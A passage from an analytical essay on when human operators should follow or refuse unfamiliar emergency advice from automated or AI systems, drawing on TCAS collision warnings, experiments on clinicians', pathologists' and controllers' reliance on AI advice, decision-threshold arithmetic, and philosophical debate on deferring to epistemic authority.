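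Under the usual procedure, a pilot who receives an RA disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly it instead, and cites EUROCONTROL's evidence of poor compliance as a reason to use it. The aircraft starts to change its vertical speed without delay if the autopilot is on, and a pilot who is flying manually is shown what to do. In 2017 EUROCONTROL listed the function as available on every Airbus model except the A340.

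Flying RAs automatically should help most when pilots would otherwise respond slowly or too weakly. In the pilot survey, crews made no manoeuvre at all in 46 percent of the cases where they had not followed an RA, and too weak a manoeuvre in 35 percent. With automatic flying, the aircraft carries out the RA even if a distracted or hesitant pilot does nothing. A pilot who is convinced that the RA is wrong can still take over. EUROCONTROL found that automatic flying was the only measure available to flight crews that could reduce the consequences once a pilot had failed to respond correctly.

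Airbus also tries to prevent needless RAs. Many occur when an aircraft is climbing fast towards its assigned altitude and another is in level flight 1,000 feet above that altitude. A second function slows the climb after the first traffic warning, so that no RA follows. With fewer needless RAs, pilots should find it easier to take the remaining ones seriously.

Flying an instruction automatically is safe only if the system giving it is reliable. The 737 MAX crashes showed how dangerous an automatic response to a faulty sensor can be. Airbus can reasonably automate the response to resolution advisories (RAs) because regulators already expect pilots to follow nearly all of them, but this is justified only under the same conditions that justify requiring pilots to obey.

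### What justifies a rule of obedience?

TCAS has a handful of possible outputs, so engineers can study what happens after each one, and pilots know before an emergency roughly what they may have to do. A general-purpose AI system might propose almost anything the equipment allows. In the invented control room described earlier, the shift could hardly have had a rule about opening that healthy line, because nobody had expected anyone to suggest it.

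The short list also makes thorough testing possible. Engineers run TCAS through large numbers of simulated encounters, and a network of American radars had recorded more than 550,000 encounters with RAs by 2017. Londner and Moss warn that the simulations may underestimate the risk of collision if they assume that pilots always respond in the standard way. Poor compliance therefore weakens some of the evidence for the rule, but is no reason for pilots to comply less. Even an excellent overall record for an AI system is weak evidence about a proposal unlike any it has made before.

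The tests of TCAS count even if pilots don't understand how it reached its decision. Since 2008 the FAA has funded a successor, ACAS X, that looks up the best action in a table instead of following hand-written rules. An optimisation program computes the table in advance from a statistical model of how aircraft move. No pilot could follow that calculation in 35 seconds, but engineers can still test the results because the system chooses from a similarly short list of manoeuvres.

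Coordination gives pilots a reason to obey even if they could find a better manoeuvre themselves. When two crews receive coordinated RAs, each relies on the other to comply, so a crew that refuses its RA endangers people who followed theirs. This reason didn't apply in 84 percent of the encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski recorded, because only one aircraft received an RA. It usually doesn't apply to an AI system's proposal to a single control room either, but it might if the same system were directing neighbouring control rooms and each plan depended on the other.

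Training makes RAs more familiar to pilots. About 90 percent of the pilots who described an RA they had followed said they were tested on RAs every year. The gaps in training for crossing RAs, and the 777 captain's reaction to one, suggest that training needs to cover strange instructions as well as common ones. Operators could practise following an AI system's advice in general, but they can't practise an action that nobody has thought of yet.

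The exceptions are also clear enough to apply in seconds. A stall warning or a ground warning overrides an RA, and TCAS stops issuing descend RAs below about 1,100 feet. People can write these exceptions down because they know how climbing or descending can kill a crew. Nobody can prepare such a list for an unknown action. The control-room shift would have needed an exception for when the northern route was out of service, but they didn't know that the proposal depended on that route.

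Following a needless RA also usually does little harm. The aircraft may deviate from its altitude by a few hundred feet and the controller may have some extra work, whereas opening the wrong power line could black out a city. That difference would remain even if the AI system were right as often as TCAS.

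## How do people respond to AI advice under time pressure, and do explanations help?

Rules require pilots to obey collision warnings, but people who get other kinds of advice from a machine usually have to judge it for themselves. Researchers have tested how well people do this using simulated fires, patients and aircraft. In some experiments nearly everyone followed bad advice, while in others people ignored most of the good advice that contradicted their own judgment. Much of the difference seems to come from whether people had settled on an answer before they got the advice.

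### A robot that everyone followed

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) describes an experiment in which 26 people first spent time with a guide robot when nothing was wrong. Half of them saw it guide people badly. Minutes later, the researchers set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and all 26 participants chose to follow the robot's instructions.

The 13 people who had seen the robot fail are too few to show that a bad record makes no difference. Even if one in ten such people would refuse to follow it, a group of that size would have a one in four chance of including no one who refused. Participants may also have followed the robot because they assumed that researchers would not put them in real danger.

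In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Most people still did not leave by the safe way they had come in. Some may have waited instead of entering the room, but they still gave up an easy, familiar exit because of a machine's odd instruction. The men at Mann Gulch, by contrast, chose the familiar option over an odd instruction when they ran for the ridge.

### Experts with seconds to decide

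Later experiments tested people who knew the task. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, recruited 34 doctors and a nurse practitioner trained in treating serious injuries. Each listened to twelve spoken reports, adapted from real cases, about injured children and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The reports lasted about a minute and a half, and participants had 30 more seconds to finish answering.

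In three of the twelve cases, participants had no AI support. In another three, a display summarised the patient's condition, and in the remaining six, the display also gave recommendations once the report had ended. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong. With both the summary and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without support. The summary alone made no statistically significant difference.

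It is unclear how much of this gain came from the recommendations. In a third of the decisions that should have come with a recommendation, the participant answered and moved on before it appeared. Decisions were also not detectably more accurate when the recommendation was correct than when it was wrong.

When a correct recommendation contradicted a wrong answer that a participant had already chosen, participants switched 15 times and kept their answer 51 times. When a wrong recommendation contradicted a correct answer, they switched twice and kept their answer 29 times. They therefore resisted nearly all of the bad advice, but they also rejected most of the good advice that could have helped them.

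Twelve participants said they had ignored the recommendations. An emergency doctor said that disagreement with the AI was useful, even if the AI was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". A surgical resident expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" with a real patient.

Pathologists gave AI advice more weight under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with predictions from a working AI system. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

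The researchers measured reliance by how far an expert's estimate had moved compared with how far it remained from the AI's prediction:

reliance = |second estimate − first estimate| ÷ (|second estimate − AI prediction| + |second estimate − first estimate|)

A score of 0 means the expert kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's. An expert who moved from 20 to 30 percent when the AI predicted 40 would score 0.5. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

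This measure counts any change as reliance, even a change in the wrong direction. If the same expert had moved from 20 down to 10 percent, the score would still be 0.25. Hurried estimates probably vary more, so the countdown could raise the score even if nobody relied more on the AI. In a regression analysis that accounts for direction, the AI's prediction also had more weight under the countdown (0.48 against 0.41). Time pressure therefore probably increased reliance, but only slightly.

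The AI system reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. Its benefit was less clear at the 25 percent minimum of tumour cells that laboratories need for one type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or 7 percent, an expert who had been on the correct side of that threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, an expert followed it from the wrong side to the correct one. Harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown (19 each), but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 without it.

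Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, set the shortest time limits. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side. They then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

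Across all trials, including those in which the AI's advice was correct, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

They also report "algorithm aversion", with cadets rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. The cadet figure is probably misleading, because the analysis appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Each cadet did five of the easier trials, and about 44 percent of trials came with AI advice, so there should be roughly 520 easier trials with advice. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI confirmed it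 would then count as having rejected correct advice. This must have happened often, because cadets had been right 77 percent of the time during practice.

The experiment gives better evidence on how people use a system's record. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when told the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 percent when told it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference to them. Members of the public responded almost equally to advisers described as extensively tested and those described as still in testing.

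### Without a time limit

People also follow bad advice when nobody is hurrying them. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 nurses. Each participant reviewed data from ten patients and rated, from 0 to 10, how worried they were that each patient would need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 percent, while the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100 percent. Good performance meant worrying more about emergency patients than about the others, so a drop of more than 100 percent presumably means participants worried more about the patients who were not emergencies.

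*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) reports an online experiment in which higher stakes did not make people better at judging an AI system's advice. The 52 participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of cartoon-like creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI system that was right 70 percent of the time. Some could lose a £4.50 bonus and read that the disease was life-threatening. The rest could lose only £1.50 and read that it was mild.

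With AI support, participants in the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis than those in the low-stakes group. They were no more accurate, and were more likely to give a wrong diagnosis when the AI did. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to stick to a correct diagnosis when the AI contradicted it. Johnson estimates that this benefit disappeared when the stakes were high. The high stakes were only a few pounds, far less than responsibility for someone's life, but the result gives little reason to expect that fear of a mistake will make operators better judges of advice.

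### Did the intensive care doctors recognise danger?

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes the most realistic of the experiments. In it, 38 intensive care doctors worked one at a time in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, by choosing hourly doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure.

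After a doctor chose the doses, a screen showed an AI recommendation that the researchers had written. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and the other two called for far too much or too little of one or both drugs. The doctors could revise their doses, and then said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

Over 228 trials, the doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92 percent for the unsafe recommendations, but that figure is not comparable with the 29 percent because it also includes doctors who did not stop the recommendation but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The 29 percent does not include such requests, although doctors asked for a second opinion in 36 percent of the trials with safe recommendations.

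These doctors could clearly tell safe advice from unsafe advice, but if most advice is safe, rejecting 29 percent of it means rejecting many safe recommendations. If one recommendation in twenty were unsafe, doctors who behaved the same way would stop about 40 unsafe recommendations and 275 safe ones out of every 1,000.

Not all of those 275 would be serious mistakes, because the doctor would give a different dose that might work just as well. Nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient with sepsis, and the doctors' first choices varied widely even though they had the same information. The researchers relied on specialists' opinions to decide which recommendations were safe.

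The experiment can't fully separate danger from unfamiliarity, because the unsafe doses were both harmful and unlike anything most doctors would prescribe. A doctor who rejected any dose far from their own would have done well. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed the 19 doctors whose eye movements they could track. On average, these doctors' final noradrenaline doses differed from the safe recommendations by 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute and from the unsafe ones by 0.30.

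The eye movements fit that explanation. When the recommendation was unsafe, doctors looked at the AI's screen 37 percent more often, but they didn't look more at the patient, the monitor or the chart. If they had been trying to work out whether an odd dose might suit this patient, they would probably have gone back to the patient's data. But they had just examined the patient and may have remembered what they needed.

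In at least one case, the doctors had a good medical reason to object. The patient had leaky, infected heart valves and raised blood pressure, and the AI recommended a large increase in a drug that would raise it further. The researchers had also told the doctors that they could disagree with a recommendation without judging it dangerous enough to stop. Some doctors therefore probably recognised danger, but there is no way to tell how many.

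Festor and colleagues call this problem the "mysterious oracle dilemma". An AI system that improves on ordinary care must sometimes recommend something doctors would not have done, and doctors must then distinguish new and better treatments from harmful ones. The experiment included no recommendation that was both unusual and better than ordinary care.

The doctors were also under no time pressure and spent five or six minutes on each patient. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for senior doctors. An operator with one minute to act would rarely have that option. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse urged the doctor up to three times to change their mind. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted unsafe advice.

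### Sound advice that doesn't match one's own method

A study of air traffic controllers was a better test of unfamiliarity because all the advice was workable. In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) use the term "strategic conformance" for the fit between a machine's way of solving a problem and a person's. They asked 16 professional controllers to resolve conflicts, in which aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other.

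According to the Delft student aerospace magazine Leonardo Times, the researchers varied the fit by using two sources for the suggestions. Half replayed the controller's own solution to the same conflict, recorded in an earlier simulation. The other half used a colleague's different but workable solution. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster.

This is the most direct evidence that people undervalue sound advice because it differs from what they would do. But the advice was only mildly unfamiliar, since a controller who would have turned one aircraft knows what happens if the other turns instead. Rejecting the suggestion also had little downside, because the controller's own solution worked too.

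The controllers also rejected 61 of 256 of their own solutions, or 23.8 percent, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a description of the follow-up project. The university suggests that controllers may be inconsistent over time. They may also have trusted the solutions less because they thought a machine had produced them. The doctors' rejection of 29 percent of safe advice looks less surprising given that the controllers rejected nearly a quarter of their own solutions when a computer presented them.

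*Automation transparency and personalized decision support* describes a similar experiment with nine trainee controllers. They too accepted their own solutions more often, by about as much as in earlier studies, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few participants, the lack of significance is only weak evidence against the earlier result.

Leonardo Times concludes that operators could be much more willing to accept automation that adapts to them individually. That makes sense for routine traffic, where several solutions work equally well. In an emergency, however, this adaptation could remove the unfamiliar proposals that operators need most. For example, an AI system that had learned to match the habits of the men at Mann Gulch would have proposed running for the ridge.

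### Do explanations help?

Nagendran and colleagues describe the usual argument for explanations, which is that users who know why an AI system made a recommendation can "debug" it and reject it if it is bad. The doctors in the intensive care experiment saw four explanations with every recommendation. One showed how much better the AI rated its chosen doses than the alternatives, and another gave the predicted effect on the patient's risk of death. The others listed the five patient details that counted most and the three past cases that most influenced the AI.

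Doctors looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but not clearly more at the explanations beside them. Their eyes rested on each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference that could easily be chance with only 19 doctors. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but the ones they rated highly were not the ones they looked at most. Every doctor saw the explanations every time, so the experiment can't show whether doctors would have made worse decisions without them.

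In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) compared advice with and without explanations. They asked 16 hospital staff, mostly ward managers, to accept or decline suggested changes to a nursing schedule. Some suggestions came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". On average, staff accepted 4.44 of six suggestions without reasons and 4.50 of six with them. The task wasn't an emergency. The researchers also didn't score the suggestions as right or wrong, so the reasons could have helped staff choose better suggestions without changing how many they accepted.

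These results may be weak because a reason helps people separate good advice from bad only if they can check the reason. In the invented control room, the shift could not check a note about the northern route's spare capacity. A note telling them to look at a live meter on that route would be more useful, because the meter would read zero if the route were disconnected. The shift would not need to trust the AI system or solve the whole problem again.

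This would explain why the intensive care explanations seemed to do so little. A doctor at the bedside cannot check an AI system's prediction of a patient's risk of death, or whether certain past cases deserved the influence they had. Radiology provides some direct support. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of AI-assisted chest X-ray reading, reports that explanations people can verify encourage them to check the image. The study's introduction notes that whether someone accepted AI advice doesn't show whether they went back to the evidence.

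However, people often don't check advice even when they can. In the Ohio State experiment, some predictions came with notes on the patient's data, but the notes had very little influence, even when they contradicted the prediction. In Rollwagen and colleagues' study, staff could have compared each reason with the schedule in front of them, but when they were given reasons, the share of their viewing time they spent on the schedule fell from 73 to 65 percent. The researchers think the reasons may have reduced the need to check. The reasons may also have made people feel that they had checked when they hadn't.

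Pathologists could see which cells the AI system had marked and compare them with the image. They gave less weight to the AI's poorer predictions than to its better ones, but still shifted their own judgements towards the poorer ones. They had only ten seconds to inspect hundreds of cells. To be checkable in an emergency, an explanation has to direct the operator to something they can confirm almost at a glance.

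The argument also overlooks that an explanation can prevent a wrongful refusal even if nobody can verify it. Walter Rumsey thought he would probably have entered the escape fire at Mann Gulch if he had understood it. He could not have tested the idea in the few seconds he had, but hearing the reason for it might have been enough. Unfortunately, a plausible reason for a harmful action could be just as persuasive, so such explanations would make people more willing to follow unfamiliar advice without making them better at judging it.

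Telling people how uncertain an AI system is can also cause problems. Rollwagen and colleagues gave participants forecasts of staffing needs, with a shaded band showing the range of likely values. Participants often misread the band when asked which days were most or least uncertain. Their average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, although their decisions were about as accurate as before. In an emergency, lower confidence could make operators hesitate more without improving their judgement.

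### Which came first, the answer or the advice?

The table puts the experiments in order of how soon the advice arrived after people had given an answer of their own.

| Experiment | Participants | Time limit | When the advice came | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot evacuation | 26 people | None reported, but alarms and smoke | Before they had chosen a way out | All followed the robot |
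| Patient monitoring | 462 nursing students and nurses | None reported | Together with the patient's data | Did very badly when predictions were wrong |
| Tumour cells | 28 pathology experts | 10 seconds for half the images | Two weeks after their own estimate | Moved about halfway to the AI's prediction |
| Invented disease | 52 people online | None reported | In a second round, after a first round alone | Typically kept 33% to 42% of correct answers that the AI contradicted |
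| Aircraft | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | 7 or 10 seconds | Just after their own answer | Followed 8% (cadets) and 18% (public) of wrong advice |
| Injured children | 34 doctors and a nurse practitioner | 30 seconds after the report | Usually just after their own answer | Kept 29 of 31 correct answers and 51 of 66 wrong ones |
| Intensive care | 38 doctors | None | Just after their own choice of doses | Would stop 83% of unsafe and 29% of safe advice |

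People relied on the advice most when they had not recently given an answer of their own. Those who had just answered usually kept their answer, whether it was right or wrong. Johnson's participants had answered before, but pilot tests suggested that people did not notice they were seeing the same pictures again. The pathologists had made their estimates two weeks earlier and are unlikely to have remembered them.

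Expertise explains some of the difference. Cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, and pathologists with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower on reliance than those with less than five. But expertise can't explain all of it. The pathologists were experts and still gave the AI's prediction nearly as much weight as their own, while members of the public, who were novices at recognising aircraft, rejected most of the wrong advice.

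The type of decision matters too. A pathologist who is unsure can choose a number between their own estimate and the AI's, so even a cautious expert will tend to move partway toward the AI's estimate. Control room operators must either disconnect a power line or leave it connected, so a reliance score of 0.54 does not mean that people would follow 54 percent of emergency proposals.

Time pressure seems to make people stick to whichever judgement came first. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, neither with experts. In one, Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. In the other, Cao and colleagues gave the advice after people had answered, and more time made them more likely to accept it. This tendency would also explain why studies disagree about whether time pressure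 makes people rely on machines more or less.

Trained operators usually have a response in mind within seconds of an alarm. An AI proposal that arrives later competes with that response, and time pressure should make operators more likely to reject the proposal wrongly. Kahn and colleagues cite a possible example from 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Operators who have no idea what to do may instead follow almost any proposal, like the people with the robot.

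Mastrianni and colleagues cite evidence that making people decide before they see the advice makes them less likely to accept it, whether it is good or bad. Showing the advice first would presumably increase acceptance of both, so changing the order would not solve the problem.

### Has anyone tested sound advice that looks wrong?

None of these experiments reproduces the choice at Mann Gulch, where a sound proposal looked dangerous and there was no time to check it. The trauma experiment comes closest in time pressure. Its participants accepted only 15 of the 66 correct recommendations that contradicted their answers. But transfusion and brain surgery are standard treatments, so the participants disagreed with the recommendations without finding them strange. The controllers received sound advice that differed from their own plans, but it didn't look dangerous.

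When the advice in these two studies looked strange, it was also bad. The intensive care doctors saw extreme doses that would have harmed the patient, and the robot pointed to a dark room when there was a safe exit elsewhere. Refusing all strange advice would have earned a perfect score in both studies, although it would have been fatal at Mann Gulch. The doctors' high rate of stopping unsafe advice is therefore not evidence that they would have accepted a strange treatment that worked.

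The intensive care simulation could test this by also recommending extreme doses that are correct because of a detail in the chart that most doctors would miss. Doctors would have a minute to decide. If they stopped these recommendations as often as the harmful ones, they would be reacting to how unusual the dose was rather than how dangerous it was. Some doctors could receive no explanation, others a general reason, and others a pointer to the exact line in the chart. If explanations work by letting people check the advice, the pointer should help most. If the general reason worked just as well, the doctors would only have needed the advice to make sense, and a similar reason would probably have persuaded them to accept a harmful dose too.

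## How can an operator weigh following against refusing?

Operators who can't tell whether an unfamiliar proposal is right can still work out a threshold probability. If the proposal is more likely than that to be right, following it is a better bet than refusing. The threshold varies enormously between emergencies because it depends on how much harm a wrong proposal would do and how well the operators would fare without it. Doctors have reasoned this way since the 1970s about whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease.

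### Deriving the threshold

Let q be the chance that the proposal is right. If the operator follows it, the loss is R when it is right and W when it is wrong, with W greater than R. The familiar option has an expected loss of D. The losses can be deaths, homes without power or anything else, as long as all three are in the same unit. Following the proposal has an expected loss of

qR + (1 − q)W

and is the better bet when this is less than D. Rearranging gives the threshold:

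q > (W − D) ÷ (W − R)

Suppose the city in the invented control room has 600,000 homes. If the shift opens the healthy line, no homes lose power if the AI system is right, and all of them do if it is wrong. Following the drill cuts off 90,000 homes either way. The threshold is therefore (600,000 − 90,000) ÷ 600,000, or 85 percent. If the 94 percent on the display is accurate, the shift should follow the recommendation.

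That calculation ignores how long each outage lasts. If the drill leaves each home without power for three hours and a citywide blackout lasts eight, the losses are 270,000 and 4.8 million home-hours. The threshold then rises to 94.4 percent, and the same recommendation falls just short of it.

In two extreme cases, the operator doesn't need to know q. If the familiar option is as bad as the worst the proposal could do, any chance that the proposal is right makes it worth following. If the familiar option does no more harm than the proposal would do even if it were right, the operator has no reason to follow the proposal.

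The formula uses a single D, which assumes that the familiar option does equally well whether the proposal is right or wrong. The medical version in *The threshold model revisited* gives each of the four outcomes its own value: treating or not treating, with or without the disease. If the familiar option loses Dr when the proposal is right and Dw when it is wrong, the threshold becomes

q > (W − Dw) ÷ [(W − Dw) + (Dr − R)]

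Suppose the drill is less likely to save the rest of the city when the northern route is out of service, and its expected loss in that case is therefore 200,000 homes. The threshold based on homes lost then drops from 85 to 82 percent.

### Thirteen percent or eighty?

At Mann Gulch, the outcomes that mattered were living and dying, so R is 0 and W is 1. If s is the chance of surviving by running, then D is 1 − s and the threshold is s. A man should have followed Dodge if the escape fire gave him a better chance of surviving than running did.

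Two of the 15 men other than Dodge survived, so in hindsight a man needed only about 13 percent confidence in Dodge to be better off in the ashes. But a man who believed he had an 80 percent chance of surviving by running needed to be more than 80 percent sure that Dodge was right. Two men who both thought Dodge had a 60 percent chance of being right could reasonably have made opposite choices if they disagreed about their chances of reaching the ridge.

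The crew's disagreement with Dodge may thus have been more about whether they could reach the ridge than about Dodge himself. In *Young Men and Fire*, Maclean (1992) quotes Rumsey repeating to himself that he would be safe on the ridge, although he couldn't see it for most of the climb and thought it "might be a mile and a half or a hundred feet" away. Dodge told the Board of Review that he had not expected himself or the crew to reach the top. Rothermel writes that most of the men "either thought they could outrun the fire or saw no other alternative". If so, shouting that nobody could make the ridge might have done more good than explaining how burned grass could protect them, provided anyone could hear it.

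Some of the men probably also doubted Dodge. Sallee told Maclean in 1978 that "we thought he must have gone nuts". Holt and Cornelissen take this as a reaction to seeing Dodge lie down in his fire, but in Maclean's text Sallee is describing the moment Dodge lit it. That makes Weick's use of the phrase more defensible, although Sallee was speaking 29 years after the fire.

The 13 percent survival figure is rough even in hindsight. If the four men found furthest up the gulch were never with Dodge, two of the remaining 11 survived, or 18 percent. The route mattered more than whether those four are counted, since half of those who climbed beside Dodge's fire lived and none of the other runners did. All 15 were running from the same fire, so a small change in the wind might have saved or killed several of them at once.

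The calculation also assumes that everyone in the ashes would have lived if Dodge was right. Roughly one in eight of the men in Pulaski's tunnel died. If the escape fire had carried the same risk, the threshold would have been s divided by 0.875. A threshold of 13 percent would have risen to 15 percent, and one of 80 percent to 91 percent. Neither increase would have changed the decision of a man who saw how poor his chances on the slope were.

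### The order as evidence about the ridge

A proposal can itself be a sign that the familiar option is failing. Dodge was at the front, where he could see more than his men, and he wanted to live too. He would hardly have stopped to light grass with the fire 50 yards behind him if he had thought the ridge was within reach.

Suppose a man gives himself an 80 percent chance of reaching the ridge. He thinks a foreman would light such a fire in 5 percent of the situations where the ridge was reachable and in 60 percent of those where it wasn't. Out of 100 such situations, the foreman lights a fire in 4 of the 80 where running would work and in 12 of the 20 where it wouldn't. Once the man sees Dodge light the fire, he should lower his estimate of reaching the ridge to 4 in 16, or 25 percent. Following Dodge is then the better choice if he thinks it has even slightly more than a 25 percent chance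 of saving him.

This inference works only if the proposer has assessed the familiar option and would have chosen it if it were good enough. If the control room's AI system recommended opening the healthy line only because that would spare 90,000 homes, its recommendation would not be evidence that the drill would fail. If the system also gave its estimate for the drill, the shift could compare the two estimates, though both would depend on the same database.

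### What strangeness proves

Operators tend to treat a proposal's strangeness as a sign that it is wrong. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how strong a sign it is. The result depends on how often right proposals look strange, how often wrong ones do, and how often the source is right overall.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system is right 95 percent of the time, and operators find 5 percent of its right proposals and 50 percent of its wrong ones strange. Out of 10,000 proposals, 9,500 are right and 475 of those look strange. Of the 500 wrong ones, 250 look strange. A strange proposal therefore has a 475 in 725 chance of being right, or about 66 percent.

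Those figures might describe ordinary operations, where the right action is usually one that operators know. In an emergency, the usual actions may no longer work, so the right action will more often be unfamiliar. The AI system may also be less accurate because it has encountered few similar situations. The table shows how much these two changes matter.

| Invented conditions | Right and strange, per 10,000 | Wrong and strange, per 10,000 | Chance that a strange proposal is right |
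|---|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate; 5% of right proposals look strange | 475 | 250 | 66% |
| 95% accurate; 40% of right proposals look strange | 3,800 | 250 | 94% |
| 70% accurate; 40% of right proposals look strange | 2,800 | 1,500 | 65% |

Strangeness is strong evidence in the first row, because a wrong proposal is ten times as likely as a right one to look strange. In the other two rows, a wrong proposal is only 1.25 times as likely to look strange, so strangeness is weak evidence. The 65 percent in the last row comes almost entirely from the AI system's lower accuracy. An operator there should worry much more about whether the system can handle this kind of emergency than about how strange its advice looks.

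People easily get this wrong by neglecting base rates, which means ignoring how common something is before new evidence arrives. In the first row, right proposals outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a strange proposal is still more likely to be right than wrong, even though wrong proposals look strange ten times as often. An operator who considers only how often each kind looks strange may conclude that a strange proposal is almost certainly wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which examines base-rate neglect in people using AI advice, warns that users' biases can compound an AI system's errors.

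Whether a 66 percent chance of being right is enough depends on the situation. It is well below the control room's threshold of 85 percent, so the shift should cut off the 90,000 homes. On the slope, it would have been several times the chance a man needed to justify following, unless he had good reason to think he could outrun the fire.

### Should an expert's word replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers have long debated how far a layperson should defer to an expert whose reasoning they can't follow. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers how a novice could decide which of two rival experts to believe. The novice can compare their arguments, ask how many other experts agree with each, and check their credentials, interests, biases and track records.

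Few of these help an operator who has only a minute to act. The operator has no time to hear arguments, and an AI system's track record may cover few emergencies. Agreement from a second system may also be weak evidence. Goldman argues that further experts add nothing if they would have agreed with the first one whether or not that expert was right. This would apply to a second AI system reading the same outdated database.

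The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks that once someone has identified a reliable authority, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons on the matter, not just get extra weight. This is the preemption thesis. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), Zagzebski says she aims to defend belief on authority against the modern assumption that the self is the ultimate authority over itself.

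*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) traces the main argument for preemption to Joseph Raz. According to this argument, if an authority has a better track record than you, you do best by always adopting its view, because mixing in your own judgement moves your error rate back towards your own. Suppose an AI system is right 95 percent of the time and an operator 80 percent, on choices between two actions, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree in 23 cases out of 100, and the AI system is right in 19 of those. An operator who overrules it every time they disagree is right 80 percent of the time, the same as without it.

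The argument addresses what an operator should believe, but the operator must also decide whether to follow the proposal. Nineteen out of 23 is 83 percent, just below the control room's threshold of 85 percent, so the shift could justifiably refuse even if it accepted that the AI system was probably right. At Mann Gulch, a man could have been better off following Dodge even if he thought Dodge was probably wrong.

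Another part of Zagzebski's view is also hard to apply to actions. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority* explains that, for her, the reason to adopt an authority's belief doesn't depend on the belief's content. If the authority had believed the opposite, you would have had the same reason to believe that. She applies this even to thermometers and GPS devices. The idea fits TCAS fairly well, since "climb" and "descend" carry similar risks in most encounters, but it doesn't fit a system that might propose any action, because the harm from a wrong proposal depends on the action.

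Critics have challenged Zagzebski to explain what someone should do when an authority says something absurd. Her own example is a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills, and she replies that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends preemption but rejects this reply because it relies on the reasons that the doctor's word is supposed to have replaced. He thinks strangeness alone is no reason to reject an expert's judgement. For example, a student may find an argument obviously invalid and still be right to accept a logic teacher's word that it is valid.

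Grundmann compares a layperson's reaction to seeing red objects under a red lamp. Once you know about the lamp, how red the objects look is no evidence of their colour. In terms of Bayes' rule, right and wrong proposals look equally strange in such a case, so strangeness leaves the odds unchanged. That may be true of a beginner in a logic class, but it isn't true of the 4,000 pills, since doctors who are right almost never prescribe that many. It also wasn't true of the officer who pulled his crew out of the burning house because the fire was behaving oddly. How much weight operators should give to strangeness is therefore a factual question about how well their reactions separate good proposals from bad ones.

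Even on Grundmann's view, the operators can sometimes refuse. In a footnote, he allows people to reject a judgement because it is strange when they have only weak evidence that its source is an expert. He also limits preemption to reasons that the expert has probably taken into account. An operator who had seen a maintenance crew leave for the northern route that afternoon would have evidence that the AI system lacked, and that evidence would count in full. Other experts' disagreement counts too.

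Jäger, who rejects preemption as a general rule, tells a story that is closer to Dodge's order. When the philosopher Józef Bocheński was a trainee pilot, he planned a long flight at 9,500 feet by way of points A and B. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by way of C and D. Bocheński asked why, but the instructor got into his plane and set off without answering, and Bocheński eventually did as he was told.

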